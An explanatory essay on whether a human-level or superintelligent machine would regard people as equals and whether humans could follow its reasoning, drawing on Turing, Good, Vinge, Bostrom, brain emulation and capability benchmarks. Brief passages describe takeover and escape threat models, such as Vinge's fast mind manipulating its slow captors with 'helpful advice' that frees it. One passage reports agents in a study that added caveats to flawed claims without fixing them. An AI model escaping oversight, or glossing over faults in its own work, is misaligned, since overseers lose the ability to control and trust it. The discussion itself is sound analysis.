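# Would a Human-Level Machine See People as Intellectual Equals, and Could People Follow a Superintelligent One?

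## What would it mean for a machine to be our intellectual equal?

Researchers have wanted a machine that reasons as well as a person for about as long as computers have existed. That goal raises the questions of whether such a machine would treat people as its intellectual equals, and whether people could still follow the reasoning of a later machine that went well past the human level. The answers matter for oversight, which is people's ability to judge, correct and stop what a machine does.

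One argument connects the two questions in three steps. First, engineers reproduce human intelligence in a machine. Second, because it is a reproduction, the machine works as a human mind does until it surpasses us. Third, people then face either a mind far beyond theirs or one that remains roughly their equal. These outcomes call for different kinds of oversight. People can argue with a rough equal, check its work and catch its mistakes, much as they do with one another. To oversee a mind far beyond theirs, they may need to rely on something other than their own judgement of its reasoning.

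Human-level reasoning matches a capable adult's across most intellectual tasks, though not necessarily by the same process. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch illustrated this ability with an ordinary person, who can drive through a city, talk about almost anything, sit on a jury and plan for a retirement decades off. The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom's earlier *How Long Before Superintelligence?* used the best human brains as the comparison and counted wisdom and social skill among the fields. The range between human-level reasoning and superintelligence is wide, and a machine could remain in it for a day or for decades.

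### Turing, Good and Vinge

Turing (1951) explained in *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk given on 15 May, that a digital computer is universal. It can stand in for any machine that takes in data and prints out results, because a programmer can have it calculate what the other machine would print. If a brain is a machine of that sort, a computer with the right programme will behave like a brain.

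Turing acknowledged in *Can Digital Computers Think?* that this argument assumes the brain's behaviour can be predicted by calculation, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued quantum indeterminacy rules out even in theory. The computer would also probably have to be a hundred times the size of the Manchester machine of the day, and nobody knew what programme to write. The second step needs a machine that reaches a brain's answers in something like the way a brain does, but this argument only yields a machine that gives the same answers, and leaves open how it reaches them.

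The same year, Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, rebutted a mathematical argument that machines could never emulate the whole of human intelligence. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes Turing's prediction that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. On the radio, though, Turing had said only that if this happened at all, it would almost certainly happen within the next thousand years.

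The statistician I. J. Good described how machines might overtake human intelligence. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. For a small percentage more, they could build a "baby Newton". They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine, at which point science would develop explosively. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them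 how to keep it under control.

Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early. He thought engineers would first need to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both, and would probably model the machine on humans, with vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess what its successors would be like, since machines would design them on their own principles. So his prediction that the machine would resemble a human mind may apply only to the first one.

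In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) noted that most of the controversy concerned whether anyone could build a machine that matched human intelligence. If someone could, he had little doubt that more intelligent beings would follow shortly. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are tools of rabbits. His confidence rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he acknowledged that single neurons might compute far more than most people assumed. In that case, the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and runaway growth in machine intelligence might never come.

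None of the three offered much for the second step. Turing argued about outputs, Good about the first machine only, and Vinge about timing.

### Several ways to be beyond us

Vinge distinguished two kinds of greater-than-human intelligence. Weak superhumanity, in his terms, is a human-equivalent mind running fast. In his example, a person is locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind, and Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at enormous speed. It is hard to believe that even a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight.

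*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is good at tasks that split into parallel parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, but need not be any faster at other work. Scientific American's reviewer used Einstein to illustrate all three. The speed version finds general relativity within an hour instead of a decade, the collective version is a team of Einsteins, and the quality version is to other people what Einstein was to someone with an intellectual disability.

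These three forms pose very different problems for anyone trying to keep up. A fast mind of human design takes steps that a person could have taken, so people could read any part of its record, though the whole would be far too long. A collective mind resembles a large scientific field, which already no single member knows in full. A mind of higher quality is the hardest to follow, because people may be unable to understand even an individual step. These differences may not last, however. According to the guide's summary, Bostrom thinks the forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each does well at the outset, but share the same "indirect reach", since any of them could eventually produce the others.

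The standard picture of the other outcome, rough equality, is a slow transition. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes one in which machines reach average human intelligence, but some people remain smarter than them for fifty years. People spend those years working with the machines "as equals", testing and retesting their programming. They are equals in the sense that human ability varies a great deal and the machines' ability falls within that range.

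### Why "human-level" is a poor single number

That picture treats intelligence as a single quantity, like height. But each machine so far has been far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. In a classic 1998 description, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared human competence to a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computing is a flood rising over this landscape. It reaches the peaks last because people are best at the abilities that were long important for survival.

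A better measure compares machines with humans one domain at a time. In *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work, Yudkowsky grades machine performance within a single class of problems as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. Weakly superhuman means better than all humans most of the time and better than most humans all of the time. Optimal means that nobody could do better. For example, perfect play by both sides in noughts and crosses ends in a draw, so even a superintelligence can't beat a competent person.

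An average across domains can hide large differences in ability. Suppose a capable adult scores 100 on each of four tasks. One machine also scores 100 on all four, while another scores 190 on two and 10 on the others. Both machines average 100, so both are "human-level". People could work with the first as they would with a colleague, but they would be unable to judge the second's work on the tasks where it scores 190 and would have to redo its work on the other two.

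In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) imagines a company that announces a human-level AI and invites you to try it. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. The makers reply that most people would fail too. The story shows that "human-level" can mean two things. If it means "with human limits", the makers are right. If it means "no worse than a person at anything", the machine will be far better than people at arithmetic from its first day, so it will not simply be our equal.

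Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, uses this to argue that human-level and general intelligence are different things. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Machines learn to do things that unaided people do not, such as estimating a face from a voice, recovering a password from the sound of typing, and telling from an image of the retina whether someone smokes. He concludes that humans are not general intelligences, and that a machine confined to human domains and human capacity would not be one either. He adds a thought experiment from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which the million or so fibres of an infant's optic nerve are cut and reconnected in a fixed random order. The signal would carry the same information as before, yet LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

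The examples are persuasive about gaps in what people can learn unaided. The conclusion depends more on the definition, which is so demanding that it is unclear whether anything could meet it. Yampolskiy also infers that a general intelligence is already a superintelligence, and that the change from one to the other must therefore be abrupt. That does not follow, because the time engineers take to get from one machine to the next does not depend on how we define the terms. A more modest point still holds, and it is a problem for the three-step argument. A reproduced human mind would be human-level in every respect only if its makers reproduced its weaknesses along with its strengths.

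### Equal in what?

The word "equal" can mean three things here. The first is comparable ability, so an intellectual equal is a mind that reasons about as well as yours. The second is being as likely as you are to be right about a particular question. Philosophers who study disagreement call such a person your epistemic peer on that question. A peer's disagreement is evidence against your view, so if a peer adds up the same bill and gets a different total, you have a reason to add it up again. The third is equal moral standing, which means that someone's interests count for as much as yours.

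People can be equal in ability, in how well placed they are to answer a particular question, or in moral standing, and one kind of equality does not guarantee another. Suppose two equally skilled surgeons are about to operate, but only one has seen the patient's scan. They are equals in ability but not peers on which kidney is diseased. A porter who happened to read the radiologist's report is better placed to answer that question than the surgeon who has not seen the scan. The patient is unconscious and cannot answer any question, but has the same moral standing as everyone else in the room.

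Writers on machine intelligence have long relied on these differences, sometimes without saying so. Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, and thought that we should still "feel greatly humbled". People would then rank lower in ability but remain in command. Vinge remembered a "Meta-Golden Rule" of Good's from the 1960s, though he could not trace the source, that you should treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. The rule assumes unequal ability and concerns only treatment. A machine could therefore rate human reasoning very low and still owe people, or grant them, full moral consideration. It could also find a person worth consulting on one question and useless on the next, as one would expect if either of them has uneven abilities.

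### Checking, following and grasping

Whether people could "follow" a superior machine is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a machine reports that the first fifty odd numbers, from 1 to 99, add up to 2,500.

Checking a result means confirming that it is right. Anyone with a calculator and some patience can do that here, but they learn only whether this total is right.

Following an argument means verifying each step. The machine might prove its result by showing that if the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, brings the sum to *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². The first odd number is 1, or 1², so the pattern holds for every *n*, including fifty. A reader who knows school algebra can check every line and still have no idea why odd numbers should have anything to do with squares.

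Grasping a result means seeing why it holds, well enough to use the idea elsewhere. If the numbers are drawn as dots, each odd number forms an L-shaped border around two sides of a square, making the next larger square. Somebody who sees this can try the idea on cubes, where a layer of blocks over three faces makes the next larger cube. Starting from one block, the layers contain 7, 19 and 37 blocks, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 must equal 4³, or 64. The algebra proves the original claim, but a reader could check every line of it without thinking of cubes.

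An overseer who can only check a finished result can accept or reject it. One who can follow the argument can also find the step where it goes wrong, and one who grasps the idea has some chance of predicting where it will fail next. People can use a result without any of these abilities. Turing pointed out that a seed grows whether or not the gardener understands germination.

Philosophers disagree about whether people can always get from the first level to the last, given enough time and help. Some argue that human minds are subject to cognitive closure, meaning that their makeup prevents them from ever forming the concepts that some truths require. The physicist David Deutsch holds instead that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood if they have enough time and memory.

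## Would a reproduced human intelligence work as ours does, and for how long?

The three-step argument depends most on its middle step, that a machine reproducing human intelligence will work as a human mind does until it surpasses us. This step claims both that the machine reasons as people do and that it stays at roughly their level for a while. Either claim could be true without the other. A perfect copy of a brain might stay at the human level for only a week, while a machine that reasons nothing like us might stay there for decades.

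### When a copy would think as we do

The case that a reproduced human intelligence would think as we do is strongest if thinking depends on functional organisation, meaning how the parts of a brain affect one another, whatever they are made of. A copy with the same organisation would go from one state to the next as the original does, and so reach its conclusions in the same way. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the neuroscientist Koene compares this to moving a program from one type of computer to another.

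*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the most literal way to reproduce a human intelligence. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it. The report distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to match a system's outward results. Suppose a system is in state *x*(*t*) at time *t* and receives an input *I*. Its next state is *x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and its output is *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system simulates it if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first system only if the states of the two systems can be paired one-to-one so that both change state according to *f*.

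Two programs that multiply whole numbers up to 999 show why the difference between simulation and emulation matters. One does long multiplication, and the other looks up each answer in a table of about a million entries. Over that range the table simulates long multiplication perfectly, but it does not emulate it. The first program can also multiply 1,000 × 1,000, while the second has no entry for it. Someone who had seen only their earlier outputs would have had no warning that the second program would fail.

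No copy of a brain is likely to meet the strict definition. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original diverge. But brains work despite much internal noise, and a copy whose errors were smaller than that noise would behave as the original might have. Such a copy is enough for the three-step argument, which only needs a machine to reason like a person, not to have the same thought at the same moment.

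The riskier assumption is scale separation, which means that there is some level of detail, coarser than individual atoms, below which the modeller can ignore what happens. Computers have such a level, since an emulator can copy the bits and leave out the electric currents, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains resemble turbulent fluids in this respect, whole brain emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants put the right level somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside the cells. Emulation also requires that a computer can calculate whatever in the brain affects behaviour, which is the assumption Turing made on the radio. It does not require a theory of consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom think no strong metaphysical assumption is needed for an emulation to fill a normal human job, and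 they treat separately the question of whether it would have experiences.

Emulating a brain requires less understanding of it than Good expected. The builders need to know what the parts are and how each one responds to its neighbours, but they don't need to know how the parts together produce intelligence. They might therefore run a mind that nobody could explain. But people already predict and correct their colleagues without knowing any neuroscience, and they could do the same with a faithful copy of a human mind.

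Nobody is close to reproducing a human intelligence. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Scientists can map every connection in a roundworm with 302 neurons, but a human brain has around 86 billion. University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain?* describes a map at that scale as far beyond present technical and economic means. Mapping cost about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and may approach $1 by 2030, but at that price mapping one human brain would still cost about $86 billion.

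A wiring diagram is also only a first step towards emulating a brain. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, an announcement of the same report, models of the roundworm now reproduce specific behaviours, and models of the whole fruit-fly brain reproduce known activity in its circuits. Researchers have run simulations that approach the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons. The best form of the argument therefore describes a machine that people probably won't build next.

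### The same answers by another route

Yudkowsky has long argued that the space of possible minds is vast and that all human minds fall within a small part of it. People share a basic brain design and an evolutionary history, which a machine need not have. If he is right, you can infer little about how something works inside from the fact that it is intelligent.

The size of the space of possible minds only shows that other designs are possible. Engineers do not pick a design at random, so the result depends on what they start from. A team that scanned a brain would end up with a design very close to the human one. The makers of today's leading systems start from human text.

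To make a language model, engineers start with a large neural network whose settings are random and adjust them, using a huge amount of text, until the network is good at predicting what comes next. They then train it further to give useful answers. Writing preserves much of human thought, so a model can learn facts, concepts, standard proofs, common mistakes and the usual ways of setting out an argument. But people write down little of their thinking process, such as the ideas they dropped after ten seconds or the vague sense that a result looked wrong, and text doesn't record the workings of the brain that produced it. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, training rewards the network for matching the outputs *O* and puts no direct pressure on it to share the rule *f*.

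Max Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, makes a similar distinction in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. He calls language models brain simulators "in a sense", but for him emulation means "replicating the very architecture that gave rise to the behavior".

A defender of the argument could reply that good prediction eventually requires good reasoning. To continue a half-finished derivation correctly, the network has to work out the next line, and for some problems there may be only a few methods that succeed. This is a fair reason to expect some overlap with human reasoning, especially where a model writes out its working in steps that it learned from people. It is a weaker reason to expect the same underlying process, because different processes can produce the same answer, as when a product is looked up in a table or worked out by long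 multiplication.

One way to look for a difference is to compare which tasks are hard for machines and which are hard for people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts many models and many tests on one scale of ability and difficulty. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* then adds groups of people to the scale as if they were models. The groups range from crowd workers to top performers such as Fields medallists.

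People were hard to place in the ranking. Highly skilled people with training in other fields scored about 22 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, which is slightly worse than guessing. Three ordinary volunteers got everything right on a puzzle test called VPCT. Many models have scored well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. To get a sensible ranking, the lab had to remove 8 of its 38 tests, the ones that are easy for people and hard for machines. With all 38 included, average people ranked above experts, partly because researchers had rarely given the two groups the same tests.

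We can't tell directly from scores how a model works. A person who had memorised every science textbook would also do surprisingly well at GPQA, but would still solve the easy puzzles that many models failed. Doing well at GPQA while failing easy puzzles is more likely in a machine that works differently from a human mind than in a human mind that knows more.

### Equal in reasoning, unequal in output

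Even if engineers made a faithful copy that reasoned exactly as well as a capable adult and took the same steps, it would differ from that adult from its first day because it would run on a computer. Its owners could speed it up by buying better hardware, and could duplicate it like any other file. Sandberg and Bostrom, citing the economist Robin Hanson, say that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact.

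If 1,000 copies each thought at 10 times human speed, together they would do 10,000 person-years of thinking in a calendar year, or about 27 person-years a day. If people needed as long to read a record of that thinking as to do it themselves, keeping up would take 10,000 full-time readers. Reading a random 1 per cent would take 100.

This is less than one person could do with 10,000 years. Each copy gets only ten years of consecutive thought in a calendar year, so a problem that requires forty years of ideas, each building on the last, would still take four years however many copies worked on it. Thinking faster also doesn't speed up experiments. A trial that follows patients for two years would still take two years, though it would feel like twenty to the copies. The copies would also begin with the same knowledge and blind spots. If the original would miss an error, a second copy may well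 miss it too, so agreement among a thousand copies could be little better evidence for a result than the judgment of one.

The figure of ten is only an illustration, and the first emulation could easily run slower than a brain, since detailed models of neurons need a lot of computing power. To show the effect of a large speed-up, *Superintelligence FAQ* describes an Einstein who makes a revolutionary discovery every five years and then moves to a computer 200 times faster. Thinking exactly the same thoughts, he would make one about every nine days.

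A copy's memory would also differ from ours, because it could keep exact records, save its whole state before trying something, and go back if the attempt failed. The copy could alter itself too. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* counts an emulation as faithful if it behaves as a human running as a computer program would, and such a human might well choose to make changes. The essay warns that fast, self-modified thinking would make this person very powerful, and that they would be cut off from the rest of humanity. Each change would also make the original person a worse guide to the copy's behavior.

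So the middle step is only partly right, even in the case most favourable to it. The copy would reason as we do, but it could immediately produce more than any person, which makes it an example of Vinge's weak superhumanity.

### How wide is the human range?

The scenario in which people work with machines "as equals" for fifty years comes from *Superintelligence FAQ*, by the blogger Scott Alexander. He offers it as one possibility, then argues that it is rigged. It uses an imaginary scale on which an average person scores 100 and Einstein 200, and machines gain two points a year, so they take fifty years to get from one to the other. Alexander objects that evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and about five million more to reach humans, whereas the difference between an average person and Einstein is ordinary variation and required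 no further redesign. On a scale that reflected this, the average person might score 98 and Einstein 100, and machines gaining two points a year would cover the difference in one year.

Bostrom, whose book the FAQ loosely follows, thinks progress need not pause at the human level. That level matters to us because it is ours, which gives engineers no reason to get stuck there. Language models may face an obstacle, because a pure imitator of human text has nothing better than human work to imitate. But a machine can also learn from its own attempts when a program can check whether they succeeded. In 2017, a version of the Go program AlphaGo that had trained only by playing against itself won 89 of 100 games against the version that had just beaten the world's top-ranked player.

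Alexander also describes how a machine that improves itself could leave the human range almost immediately. Suppose its first breakthrough in AI takes nine days, and each breakthrough makes it 10 per cent faster. The gaps between breakthroughs are then 9 days, 9/1.1 days, 9/1.1² days and so on. They add up to less than 99 days, however many there are, so the machine's speed would grow without limit within a few months. The sum is correct, but it assumes that breakthroughs never get harder to find. If each took 10 per cent more work than the last, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed, and the machine would keep making one every nine days. Alexander presents the runaway growth as a possibility and acknowledges the danger of extending a trend too far.

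These arguments depend on how wide the human range is, which researchers have measured for a few tasks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program rated about 800 on the Elo scale, a beginner's rating. About 49 years later, in 2006, the program Rybka reached 2,902, higher than any human rating before it or in the following fourteen years. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match did not make it the stronger player overall. The 1957 rating comes from an unsourced chart by Moravec, so the starting date is uncertain.

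AI also took decades to cross the range of human skill in other games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* gives about 38 years for draughts. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that Go took more than thirty years. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, finds that the strategy video game took about two decades, but the end point is one victory over a strong professional, and the program may not have been better than the best humans.

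Machines crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that they passed untrained people at sorting photographs in 2012 and a trained person in 2015. But the untrained level came from five people, and the trained level from one annotator who had practised on a few hundred images. People do not compete at sorting photographs, and hardly anyone had tried to become very good at it. A real expert might have been far better, so the human range may be wider than it looks.

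| Task | Machines at beginner level | Machines at the top human level measured | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | about two decades |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

On this evidence the human range is wide, and Alexander's second scale looks too narrow. Programs can still cross the top of the range quickly. Alexander points out that in September 2015 no program had beaten a professional at Go in a fair game, and six months later one beat the champion Lee Sedol. A professional who had relied on the thirty-year average would have had very little warning.

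Chess programs kept improving after they surpassed the best human players. By July 2020, the best program had a rating of 3,558, 676 points above the highest human rating. If human and computer ratings were comparable, the Elo formula would give the best human an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(676/400)), or about 2 per cent of the available points.

The implications of these figures for a general system are less clear. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, argues that if each narrow skill crosses the human range slowly, a machine that combines many of them should not cross it much faster. But she also gives a reason to doubt this, which is that brains may gain more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles. Human brain size correlates with intelligence at about one third, so doubling brain size,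 an increase of about seven standard deviations, would raise intelligence by about two standard deviations, which she very roughly equates with 300 Elo points. A machine that used hardware as brains seem to could therefore pass through the human range much faster than a chess program, though every step in that estimate is weak.

A reader commented under Grace's post that chess champions differ from beginners in training as well as in intelligence, which may be the bigger problem. If most of the gap comes from practice, the time machines took to cross it is weak evidence of how far apart people are in general ability. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* adds a more practical difficulty, that researchers compared many programs only with experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed beginners.

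### From average to expert since 2022

Language models are a better guide to general systems than game programs are, and they have improved faster. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, which covers technical and scientific tests, the best models matched an average person in December 2022, an educated non-specialist in February 2024 and a specialist with a doctorate in May 2025, 29 months after they matched the average person. Top performers are about as far above the experts as the experts are above average people, and the lab expects models to reach them around October 2027. These estimates are rough because most of the human groups are based on only two to four scores each. The tests also leave out much of what experts do at work, such as coping with ambiguity or completing long projects.

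METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* explains that a system with a 50 per cent time horizon of one hour succeeds, on average, at half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons doubled about every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025, compared with about every seven months on the earlier trend. Going from a horizon of one working day (8 hours) to one working month (170 hours) requires about 4.4 doublings, which take about 15 months at the faster rate and 31 at the slower. The essay considers a return to the slower rate by 2027, since the recent gains may have come from a rapid expansion of one kind of training that companies can't keep up for long.

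Mathematics has changed most abruptly. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most prestigious in the field, and in November a mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Experienced forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that another problem of that rank would be solved before the end of the year. For research problems like these, the stage of rough equality may have lasted only months. But the newsletter also suggests that this ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

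The unevenness appears even within testing. The lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single score with four. In late August 2026, it placed the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge and about level with educated non-specialists on long practical tasks. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average people but not experts. The lab says the science result may reflect breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. Only 6 per cent of the possible pairings of test-taker and test have data, and four of the ten runs of the statistical model instead placed the best models below average people on puzzles. The estimates also predate the autumn's new models, and the lab expected machines to reach expert level on the puzzles by spring 2027.

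A system's scores don't show how it achieved them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed the work itself. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent, a language model that can run programs and experiments on its own. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the model and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

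The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses closely resembled those of the human authors, as one might expect of a system that learned from human research papers. The resemblance then faded. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments, and neither fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours. Automated reviewers identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

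The study is small, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that a machine had written the papers. The main runs used a single model, Claude Opus 4.8, though a repeat of one run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed similarly. Stronger models may do better. Still, this pattern of strengths and weaknesses is hard to place on a single scale from novice to expert. A student who could do all that engineering in six days would normally know when an experiment was too small to settle anything. People are also poor at predicting such a pattern. Before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they could not resolve, but the technical work was the part that went well.

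The first step of the argument is that engineers reproduce human intelligence. Machines are matching human results in one field after another, but engineers have not yet reproduced the process that produces those results in people. The claim that the machine will therefore work as we do holds for a faithful emulation, if anyone can build one, but it covers only how the copy reasons, not how fast it runs or how many copies exist. For language models, researchers have to test task by task whether the process is shared. The final step depends on whether a machine is far beyond us or roughly our equal. The systems of 2026 are far beyond us at some tasks, roughly equal at others and worse at others still, so their time at the human level has no single start or end date. They may already have passed that level in mathematics, and may not yet have reached it in judging whether an experiment was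 worth running.

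## Would such a machine regard people as its equals?

A machine's attitude to people would consist of how it rated human ability and how it treated those it rated lower. It could rate people low and still respect their wishes, just as a surgeon may think little of a patient's knowledge of anatomy and still refuse to operate without the patient's consent.

### Rating people one task at a time

A machine that judged people accurately would need to rate them separately for each task, because the systems of 2026 are far above people at some tasks and below them at others. The ratings could differ a lot even between similar tasks. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), leading language models played repeated rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs and won more often than the 411 people who had faced the same kind of opponent. But people outperformed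 language models in the *Not Yet* (2026) tournaments of Colonel Blotto, which is also a game of outguessing an opponent. Each player divides a fixed number of troops among several battlefields and wins those where they have sent more.

These ratings determine what a machine should conclude when a person disagrees with it. Suppose the machine answers 95 per cent of yes-or-no chemistry questions correctly and a person answers 70 per cent. Suppose also that the machine is right 60 per cent of the time about whether an experiment is worth running, that the person is right 80 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. In chemistry, the chance that only the machine is right is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, and the chance that only the person is right is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, so the machine is right in 89 per cent of their disagreements.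 For experiments, the figures are 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 and 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32, so the person is right in 73 per cent of disagreements and the machine should defer to the person. Even in chemistry, the person's disagreement should lower the machine's confidence in its answer from 95 per cent to 89.

A superintelligence would outperform people at virtually everything, but by more on some tasks than on others. People would still be well placed to answer some questions about themselves, such as whether a treatment hurts.

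### Einstein, chimpanzees, gorillas, children and ants

Writers on superintelligence usually use an analogy instead of comparing individual tasks. Yudkowsky's analogy places the village idiot almost level with Einstein, as Alexander's second scale does with an average person. A machine far above both might therefore hardly notice the difference between them. This assumes that there is one scale and that the machine would judge people by their distance from itself. But a machine that needed someone to check a physics argument would notice the difference at once. Shepherds can easily tell a good sheepdog from a bad one, although both dogs are far less intelligent than they are.

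A fairly small biological difference separates chimpanzees from people, yet no chimpanzee will ever follow a proof. According to the chimpanzee analogy, another step of the same size would produce a mind whose reasoning people could not follow either. But the step that produced humans brought language, which lets people store what they learn and add to it for centuries. The next step may change less, because people already have language. Deutsch denies that such a difference in kind between people and a more intelligent mind is possible.

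The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares people facing more intelligent machines to gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to the human line and whose survival now depends on human decisions. His analogy assumes that the more intelligent species gains control, but not that it feels contempt for the other. Many people admire gorillas, yet gorillas have lost forest to people who wanted timber and farmland. The analogy breaks down because gorillas had no control over how humans came about, while engineers can design a machine, test early versions and decide whether to go ahead, though they may do these things badly.

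The most comforting comparison is with parents and children. Parents know far more than a small child and often overrule it, but most put its interests first. The comparison assumes a parent's affection, which evolved in people and would not have evolved in a machine. Parents can also justify a decision on the grounds that the child will agree with it as an adult, but people could never give that later agreement if they never caught up with the machine.

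In the ant analogy, a builder who flattens an anthill to make a road has nothing against ants but has no reason to consult them. The analogy depends on the weaker side having nothing to contribute. Unlike ants, people can state problems, check proofs and make agreements. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make an antibiotic can still ask for a cure and tell whether it worked.

### Serving ants by their own concepts

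In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made people serve them. The people have to do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts, which may not be what people consider good for ants. Seven short fictional memoirs by human servants describe how this might go.

In the first case, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. When a disease starts killing colonies, they do nothing about it, because studying disease was never one of their tasks. In the second case, the people serving the ants get their satisfaction from killing anteaters close to a colony. So they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the ants and kill them, sometimes too late. The ants cannot object to the farms because they cannot conceive of them.

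In each of the next three memoirs, the servants work under a different limit that prevents them from stopping a deadly fungus. In one, they may study the fungus but not act on what they learn. In another, they may only give information, and they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain what an infection is. In the third, they may do only what ants would recognise, so they can lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal.

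People are allowed to do much more in the last two memoirs. In the sixth, the anthill and other parts of the ants' environment are sacred, but people may otherwise do whatever they think best. They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, who remain on Earth and do not know what a planet is. In the seventh, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what people understand, and concludes that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about this for the council to discover, because an ant that could understand such travel would no longer be much like an ant.

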